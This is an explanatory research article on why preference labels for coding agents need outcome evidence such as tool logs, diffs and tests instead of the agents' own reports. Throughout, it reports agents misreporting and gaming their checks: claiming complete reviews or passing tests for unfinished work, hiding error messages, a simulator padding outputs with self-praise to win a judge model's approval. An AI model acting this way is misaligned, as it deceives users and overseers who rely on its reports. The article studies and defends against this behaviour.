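# Grounding preference labels in verified task outcomes rather than agent self-reports

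## What raters judge when an agent reports its own work

An AI agent is a language model that can open files, run commands, edit code and call other software, sometimes for hours, before sending the user a message about what it did. Developers train these agents partly on preference labels, which record a judgement by a rater, either a person or a model, that one of two responses or agent runs is better than the other. Grounding a preference label means giving the rater outcome evidence, which is information about what the agent did or achieved that does not rely on the agent's word, such as test results or the final state of the files. Without this evidence, the rater has to rely on the agent report, which is the agent's own account of its work and usually its final message.

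How much this matters depends on how often the agent's account is wrong. Researchers measured this several times in 2026 and found rates from about 2% to about 80%. The rates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### From a rater's choice to a trained agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to migrate ten modules of a program to a new library, with all tests passing. The developer samples two runs, and a rater has to pick one. Run A migrates eight modules, and its report names the two that remain. Run B migrates seven and skips three tests, but reports that all ten modules are done and all tests pass.

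*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows how a person's choices can be used to train an agent. The person watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, then chose one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Ties went into the data as an even split, and incomparable pairs were left out. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict the choices, and the policy, which is the model being trained to choose actions, then practised against the reward model's scores. This saved a great deal of human time, because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same pipeline for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect preference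 data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring them.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the chance that a rater prefers Run A to Run B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the values that the reward model gives the two runs. The right side is the logistic function of $r_A - r_B$, so the chance depends only on the difference between the values. It is 50% when the values are equal, about 73% when A's value exceeds B's by 1, and about 95% when it exceeds B's by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

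Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to both answers' rewards does not change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same request.

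The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons. If 73 raters in 100 choose a run, the fitted gap is about 1, whether they chose it because they watched its tests pass or because its closing message sounds finished. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. That assumption covers occasional slips, but not cases where raters all make the same mistake because they have read the same false sentence.

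Preference labels are only one of the signals that shape a current agent. Lambert separates preference training, which he describes as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains where the developer can verify the answer. That division is awkward for an agent's final message, which has a style and also contains factual claims about somebody's code.

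### The work, the report, and the match between them

The raters in 2017 watched the behaviour itself, in clips of one or two seconds. If the simulated robot fell over, they saw it fall. When an agent has gone through two hundred files, a rater can't review the work that quickly and tends to rely on the agent's final message instead. The rater may then be judging the work, the report, or how well the two match, and quite possibly hasn't decided which.

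| What the rater compares | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work | Eight of ten modules migrated | Seven of ten modules migrated, three tests skipped | A |
| The report, at face value | Eight modules done, two outstanding | Ten modules done, all tests pass | B |
| The match between report and work | Accurate | False about the modules and about the tests | A |

A rater who can see the code would prefer Run A on any sensible reading of the request. A rater who sees only the two messages could reasonably prefer Run B, since the user wanted ten modules and Run B's message describes ten.

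Good work doesn't guarantee an accurate report either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main repository, but the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy, so the agent had not done what the user asked. A rater who checked only the test results would have judged the run a success.

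*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) scores only how an agent reports a failure. Each of its 100 synthetic tasks begins after a known failure has already occurred: a missing attachment, a refused permission, stale data, a search that returned nothing usable, or code that did not run.

Separating the work from the report lets us define four terms. An overclaim is a statement in the agent report that the agent did or achieved more than the records show. Run B's report contains two, one about the modules and one about the tests. An omission is a gap in the work that the report leaves out without explicitly denying it. Run B's report would have contained an omission if it had described the new library calls but not mentioned the three remaining modules. A false success is a failed or incomplete run that the agent reports as complete, as in Run B. An honest failure is a failed or incomplete run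 that the agent reports as such. Run A is an honest failure, even though it completed eight of the ten modules.

"Overclaim" describes a sentence and "false success" describes a whole run, so a run can succeed and still contain an overclaim, such as a report of a check that the agent never carried out. None of the four terms depends on intent. An agent that misreads its own test output and wrongly reports a pass has overclaimed, even if it did not mean to mislead.

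### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often a coding agent's report departs from its own transcript. Each of its five scenarios gives the agent a large collection of files and asks for a one-page brief. The five tasks are auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments release can ship, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's sprint from 519 documents. The prompt also asks the agent to state how it scoped the review, so an agent that doesn't mention a gap in its review has failed to fully answer a direct question.

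Nothing in the set-up prevents the agent from finishing, since all the tools work and even the largest collection fits into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the test. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. There were 1,140 runs in total. Each model attempted each scenario twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios about code.

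Scoring has two stages. First, a program checks the transcript and counts a file as touched if even one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its helpers. This rule is generous, because 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. For runs that left files untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) then compares the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files and decides whether the agent admitted the gap, omitted it, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

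Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They overclaimed in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as misleading. By that definition, reports were misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Models differ in how they misreport incomplete work. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, with 54 omissions and 8 overclaims in 82 incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions, but it falsely claimed a full review in 36 runs and admitted the gap in the other 25.

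One Claude Sonnet 5 run opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. A GPT-5.6-terra run on the payments release reported, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but never mentioned the 85 modules it had not opened. A log of opened files is enough to show that the Sonnet report is false. The GPT report is harder for a rater to judge because its sentence about the 221 modules is true, but an ordinary reader will assume from it that the run had opened them all. By contrast, a Claude Opus 5 run on the proofs reported that it had read 74 of them line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

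Each scenario contained one to four planted defects that a user would care about, such as full card numbers stored in a database or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that falsely claimed completeness missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Runs with omissions missed 42.0%. Candid partial reviews missed the most, at 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where the defects were harder to detect. Even so, a rater who treats candour about a gap as a sign of better work will go wrong, although the candid reports did give users a reason to keep looking.

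Agents that do more thorough work don't report it more honestly either. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, helper agents that take on part of the job. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell as a share of all runs, from 46% to a little over 30% when calculated from the study's counts, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

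To check the consistency of the judge model behind the 80.4% figure, Smyth and colleagues ran it eight times on every incomplete run. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which does not affect the combined figure. The judge could still be consistently wrong, but the choice of tasks is a bigger worry. There are only five scenarios, and their designers made them large and tangled partly because simpler collections did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The figure describes long, tedious reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against extending it to agent tasks in general.

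### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

*SWE-chat* is a dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents in their everyday work. Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, sampled sessions from it at random, took one work report from each, and checked the report's claims against the preceding conversation and tool records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

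"Unfaithful" is a broader term than "overclaim". It covers claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond what the records establish. In one session, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean." That line didn't show whether the checker had found any problems, and a later check found a formatting error. The term also covers a miscounted to-do list and a confident but unproven explanation of a bug, though neither necessarily makes the agent's work look more complete than it was.

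To see which errors are typical and how much work they take to resolve, Yang and colleagues used a different collection, made up of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated task success. Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raises the averages. The minutes cover the agent's recorded response and execution time but not the pauses before the user's next message, so they don't measure human labour. The collection also excludes false claims that users failed to notice, which may well have worse consequences.

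Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the preceding records, guided by the categories of error found earlier. On 2,356 claims, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When GPT-6 Astra was given the same reports and records with just a plain request to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 59.71%. The detector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over faithful and unfaithful claims, while the plain request scored 80.42%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and the human annotations may share errors.

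### Why the rates differ so much

The research lab Transluce got a far smaller figure from much the same material. It ran a judge model over 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and its internal use of coding agents, and found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of them.

Transluce's severity requirement accounts for most of the gap between its figure and 37%. Transluce counted a case as severe only if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example a fabricated test result, or a false report about untested code that had gone live. If the transcript left the matter unclear, the case was not to be counted as severe, and a second model argued against every severe verdict. In one of Transluce's worked examples, an agent listed a new navigation link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a sign-in screen and the agent could not have seen it. Transluce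 classed this as overselling, but not as severe. It would probably count as unfaithful by the standard of Yang and colleagues, because the agent claimed more than the records support.

The difference in units makes the gap harder to explain without the severity bar. Transluce judged each session at its worst point, while Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session, so under equal standards Transluce's rate should have been higher. Transluce also found that misleading omissions are harder to catch than misstatements, because the judge has to search a whole transcript for something absent. That would lower its rate somewhat further.

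OverclaimBench uses a different denominator. Its 80.4% figure excludes every run in which the agent touched all the files. Over all 1,140 runs, the misleading share is 54.6%, which is still high, and the demanding tasks presumably explain much of the remaining difference.

Other measurements also vary with the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two existing benchmarks. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, false success made up 45–48% of failures in domains where only the agent can act on the system, but 3% in a telecom domain where the user can act on it too. On AppWorld, it reached 75.8% among coding-agent runs that made an explicit claim about their status. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied the narrower case where a tool fails and the agent has no value to report. Depending on the prompt, the agent made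 up either the missing value or an excuse for not giving it in 10–25% of cases. The most important factor was whether the tool's response flagged the failure, and agents that received a clear failure signal reported it honestly. Some overclaims therefore arise when an agent has to infer a failure that the tool did not flag.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission about files reviewed | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |
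| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission about files reviewed | All runs | 54.6% |
| Advani | False success | Failed tau2-bench runs, by domain | 3% to 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | Invented value or invented excuse | Cases of tool failure | 10–25% |
| Transluce | Severe misrepresentation of success | Coding sessions | 1.8% |

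For preference labels, it would help to know how often a rater faces a pair like Run A and Run B, where one report admits the work is unfinished and the other is misleading. None of these rates measures that directly, but OverclaimBench allows a rough estimate. If two of its 1,140 runs are drawn at random, the chance of getting one admission and one misleading report is about 15%. Real pairs share a task and often a model, and the rates vary a good deal with both, so the share in an actual training set could be quite different.

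## How a rater's missing information becomes a reward for overclaiming

When a rater sees only two messages, one honestly reporting failure and the other falsely claiming success, the label depends on how much the rater believes the false claim. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes the effects of training on labels from raters who see only part of what happened. Its main example is an agent that hides error messages. The paper doesn't cover agents that describe their own work to the rater, but its model extends easily to that case, and the incentive to mislead becomes stronger.

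### The true return and the apparent return

Write $s$ for a run, meaning the whole sequence of states that the system passes through while the agent works. Each state has some value, and the true return $G(s)$ adds those values up. The rater doesn't see $s$ itself, only observations $O(s)$, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief, where $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability that the rater gives to run $s'$ after seeing the observations. The apparent return is the rater's estimate of the true one:

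$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

A run's apparent return is the average true return of all the runs the rater thinks possible given the log, weighted by how probable the rater thinks each one is. The rater then chooses between two runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using apparent returns as the values. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't choose this way, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

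If raters saw everything, unlimited labels would determine the true return well enough to identify the best policy. When raters see only part of what happened, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) recovers the apparent return instead. Developers want to maximise a policy $\pi$'s average true return, $J(\pi)$, but training on these labels maximises its average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

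The partial view does no harm if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the runs and reasons perfectly about the environment, because the two averages are then equal. Such a rater could score a policy by working out its average performance, without looking at any run. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It is especially so during training, when the policy keeps changing and a rater's trust is based on earlier versions of it.

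### An agent that hides its errors

In the example, a user asks an agent to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on Nvidia chips. The rater sees a log of what each command printed. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or add `2>/dev/null` to the install command, which discards error messages.

When a CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error. But if the command discards its errors, a failed installation leaves no mention of CUDA in the log, and a rater has to guess whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it.

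A rater who has to guess whether a run failed can give the agent an incentive to hide errors. Suppose that skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user has a broken installation and doesn't know it. A rater who sees the error values the run at −4. A rater who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure values the run at −1.5. The silent log gets the better rating unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 80% likely, even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes. Successful installations leave the same log whether or not the agent hides errors, so always hiding them doesn't lower its ratings.

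Lang and colleagues tested this in small simulations with an artificial rater. They varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors, and the learned policy switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the threshold they calculated.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is how far the apparent return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. Each is zero otherwise. They then compare a policy with a reference, here the truly best policy.

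A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference's. The agent that discards error messages is an example. A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference's. It gives up real value to look less bad, though neither definition requires intent to mislead.

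Overjustification is the less obvious failure because the agent gives the rater additional accurate information. In a second example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The user would rather not read a long log. But if the rater tends to assume that no output means the agent skipped the job, training favours printing everything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

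Their Theorem 4.5 connects the two failures to training. It compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't maximise the apparent return with one that maximises the apparent return but isn't truly best. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

The proof is short. For any run, the apparent return equals the true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

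$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \overline{E}^{+}(\pi) - \overline{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where $\overline{E}^{+}$ and $\overline{E}^{-}$ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the policy that is best, but a lower $J$. The difference $\overline{E}^{+} - \overline{E}^{-}$ must therefore be larger, so either $\overline{E}^{+}$ has gone up or $\overline{E}^{-}$ has gone down. A rise in $\overline{E}^{+}$ together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\overline{E}^{-}$ together with a lower true return is overjustification.

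The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, that the developer has unlimited labels, and that training finds a policy that is optimal for those labels. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The theorem does not quantify the damage, and it does not apply if the policy that looks best is also the best one. How often those two policies differ in practice has to be measured.

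### When the agent writes what the rater reads

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes agents that tell the rater how things went. They mention such agents as a more speculative possibility, such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. By 2026, agents doing ordinary coding work report how the task went in their final message.

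The proof still works for such an agent if we count the message as part of the final state, because the observations then depend on the state again. But the agent now has much more control over the observations and gives up much less to get it. The agent in the CUDA example could only remove lines from a log, and had to decide whether to do so before it knew if the installation would fail. An agent that writes its own report chooses the words after it knows the outcome, and can attach the same favourable message to any state of the work. If the rater reads nothing else, the apparent return depends only on the message.

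Run A and Run B from the migration example give a sense of the size of the effect. Run A migrated eight of ten modules and reported eight. Run B migrated seven and reported ten. Count value in migrated modules, ignore the skipped tests, and let one module equal one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the rater believes 80% of "all done" reports and takes the rest to mean seven modules. Run B then looks worth

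$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 7 = 9.4$$

The rater believes Run A's more modest report and values the run at 8. That is 1.4 below Run B, so the rater prefers Run B about 80% of the time. (The match with the 80% trust is a coincidence.) A rater who can see the code values Run A at 8 and Run B at 7, and prefers Run B about 27% of the time.

| Run | Value from the message alone | Value with outcome evidence |
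|---|---|---|
| Run A: eight migrated, reports eight | 8 | 8 |
| Run B: seven migrated, reports ten | 9.4 | 7 |
| Run A's work with Run B's report | 9.4 | 8 |
| A finished run: ten migrated, reports ten | 9.4 | 10 |

When the rater has no evidence of the work done, an agent that has migrated eight modules gains 1.4 by reporting ten, and gains nothing more by migrating the last two. The rater also scores the finished run 0.6 too low. This gives an agent that has finished a reason to pad its report with proof, which would be overjustification if the padding burdened the user.

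More consistent raters would make this worse unless they had the evidence to value the runs correctly. If each module counted for two units instead of one, the share preferring Run B would rise from 80% to 94% without evidence and fall from 27% to 12% with it.

Distrusting every "all done" report doesn't help much either. The rater starts to prefer Run A once trust in these reports falls below one third. At 20% trust, such a report is worth 7.6, and Run A wins more often than not. But a run that really did migrate all ten modules sends the same message, so a rater who sees only the messages marks it down to 7.6 too, and prefers a run that migrated eight modules to one that migrated ten.

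Showing raters the code removes the bonus for Run B's false report but doesn't penalize the report. If Run B had migrated nine modules and reported ten, a rater who saw the code but judged only by the number of modules migrated would still prefer it to Run A 73% of the time.

Instead of showing raters more, a developer could try to correct the labels afterwards. Lang and colleagues studied a learning procedure that is given the rater's beliefs and adjusts for them. In three of four toy settings, it found the truly best policy where standard RLHF did not, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The correction can fail because different values can produce identical labels. In the migration example, the labels on "all done" reports fix only the weighted average of 9.4. Values of 10 for a real success and 7 for a false one fit that average, but so do values of 9 and 11, respectively.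 More labels based on messages alone would not separate these two possibilities unless the developer added other assumptions about what raters value.

### How wording changes what raters believe

The rater's trust, 80% in the example, can change with the agent's choice of words. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this effect with product descriptions, news summaries and how-to answers. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

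Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. The gap between their error counts and the researchers' was smaller for cautious texts, partly because the crowdworkers thought these texts contained more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and asserted less. Raters may well react the same way to an agent's honest report of failure, which has to say what the agent didn't do.

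A separate group scored overall quality, and their scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 (1 is a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. In another experiment, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so they are easy to miss in a rater's single overall score.

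In the migration example, wording that raised trust in Run B's report from 80% to 90% would raise its apparent value from 9.4 to 9.7 and its share of preferences from 80% to about 85%. The gain is modest, but the agent gets it without improving its work, and a reward model trained on many such labels can learn to reward the tone as well as the claim. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

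### Whether training exploits the gap

The earliest example comes from the same 2017 project in which raters compared short clips of simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters were watching the behaviour directly, but the flat image made depth hard to judge. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could estimate depth. This is only an anecdote about one task, but it shows that changing what raters could see was enough to fix the problem without changing the training method.

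In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect with language models and paid human raters. For reading comprehension, they trained Llama 2 7B on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and once with one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers.

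For programming, Wen and colleagues trained Deepseek-Coder 7B on APPS, a set of coding problems with about 34 tests each. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated a hurried rater who checks some outcome evidence but not enough.

The raters were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the coding task. The freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

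| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

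Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than chance. They spent slightly longer checking programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The trained coding model produced wrong programs that still passed the raters' three to five tests, and its code was harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

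Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This comparison matters most for grounded labels because it suggests that the harm came from what the reward didn't measure, rather than from optimisation itself.

### The dispute over the reading experiments

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2026), published in the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, reports serious problems in the code behind these results. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so the model being trained usually couldn't determine the right answer. The reward models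 received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they couldn't recognise the right answer either.

When Fluri and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time. The flaws in the programming task were milder. The software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the model's programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

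They then fixed the general reward model setting. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, asked the model to reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Their prompts also describe a check that marks which of the model's quotations match the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

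According to Fluri and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because realistic human evaluation involves truncation and missing context. The first author added that human judges in earlier experiments had also lacked full information. Fluri and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, and that the earlier judges had other aids for spotting false arguments.

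The critique seems right that we can't infer from the reading results how strongly a normal RLHF pipeline teaches models to mislead, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the story from both the model and the reward model. But a reward model given an argument without the story is a good stand-in for a rater who sees an agent's report but not the code. On that analogy, the original and repaired experiments roughly compare training without evidence to training with it, and their results differ in the direction that Lang and colleagues would predict.

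The test is rough, though, because the repair changed several things at once. In a further run, Fluri and colleagues kept the new model and the other improvements but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story mattered for learning to answer correctly. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. That didn't happen in this run, so missing information alone was not enough to reproduce the pattern.

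Their evidence is also incomplete. They repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters, so they don't know whether people would still approve more wrong answers. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Assurances of success in front of a model judge

Raters are now often models, and training can exploit gaps in their information too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates software environments by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's command. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The simulator learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate, by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields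 correctly populated" or repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

The Qwen team responded in three ways. For some of the data, they used programs to check whether a prediction was right, and gave these checks a tenth of the weight in the reward. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so that self-praise there earned nothing. They also showed the judge only the prediction, not the reasoning that led to it.

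The simulator was not reporting on its own work, so this isn't quite an overclaim in the sense used here. But the mechanism is very similar, because the policy wrote text that made success look more likely, and the judge gave credit for it. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in which an assistant called SALMON began, during training, to append comments calling its own answers helpful or perfect. However, they also cite a test with a GPT-4 judge in which a fixed persuasive reply that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Praise seems to sway a judge only when it accompanies some plausible work, which an agent that has finished most of a job can usually supply.

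In one failed experiment, the Qwen team showed a judge the true output and asked which of two predictions was closer to it. Training on those choices converged slowly. A choice between two options carries little information, and the judge's preference became unstable when both predictions were plausible but differed from the true output in surface form. So even a judge that can see the right answer may give noisy labels if the comparison is hard.

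### Poor grading as an explanation for current agents

None of these experiments shows that missing information at the labelling stage caused the misleading reports that researchers measured in 2026. The most direct argument that it did comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt found that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects, they often left parts out and then presented the work as finished. He expects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

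He bases this mostly on patterns he observed. The agents tended to skip the parts that were harder and that a program couldn't easily check. When he asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. In the migration example, this corresponds to reporting ten modules when the grader can't see the other three.

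This is one experienced user's judgement, not an experiment. Greenblatt infers the cause from the behaviour of finished models, and he says his projects are unusual and probably make the problem more visible. He also raises other explanations. For example, Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context window, which could mean that training had penalised long runs or cut them off. He isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded their current training tasks perfectly, because tasks that structurally reward looking successful could still teach the habit.

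In his experience, models used as reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and the working agent's write-up sometimes led them to credit the agent with things it hadn't achieved. Their quality ratings could also reflect actual progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results got less done but looked better. These reviewers could often have inspected the work itself, so access to outcome evidence did not ensure that they relied on it.

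## Choosing the evidence to show

For a developer who wants raters to look past the agent's report, the report is still a good place to start when choosing evidence, because different claims in it need different evidence. If the agent says that its code works and that it pushed the code to the right place, a passing test supports only the first claim. Raters need other evidence, such as a log of the push, to check the second.

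Suppose Run B from the migration example ends with a fuller message. The agent reports that it ran the full test suite, migrated all ten modules, got all tests to pass and added the changes to the user's pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project). It also says the code is ready to merge.

| Claim in Run B's report | What the claim is about | Evidence that settles it | What the evidence shows |
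|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the full test suite" | An action | Tool log | The agent ran the test command with three tests switched off |
| "I migrated all ten modules" | A change | Diff between the starting code and the final code | Seven modules changed, three untouched |
| "All tests pass" | Working behaviour | The original tests, which the developer runs on the final code | The three skipped tests fail |
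| "The changes are on your pull request" | The state of the world | Query of the pull request | It contains the agent's latest version |
| "Ready to merge" | Fitness for use | Review by an engineer who knows the program | Not ready, because the program would depend on both libraries |

Only the claim about the pull request is true. A rater who had checked that claim alone would have had a good impression of the run.

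### Tool logs and diffs

The harness, the software that runs an agent's commands and returns the results, writes the tool log. The log lists each command with its output and exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The agent chooses the commands but doesn't write the log, so the log reliably shows whether an action happened.

A log can also contain details that a truthful report omits. In one example from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent reported that it had tested its work with a fake version of psql, a database program, but didn't describe its two test scripts. A judge who saw only the agent's reports couldn't answer a question about the scripts in any of three attempts, but answered correctly all three times with the full execution log. A reviewer might not have needed that detail to decide whether to accept the work.

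A successful run in the log may belong to an earlier draft of the code than the one the agent delivered. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records. In the part about building new agents, six reports conflicted with the records, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A rater therefore needs to see whether the agent edited a file after its last successful run.

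Results from the same benchmark suggest checking claims of completion first. The records contradicted nine reports across building and optimising agents, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they fit the incentive described in the previous section, since an agent has little to gain from falsely admitting that it fell short.

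A diff is a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after the agent's work. Version-control software produces it, and the developer controls it as long as the agent cannot alter the starting copy. The diff establishes what the agent changed, but the change may have no effect.

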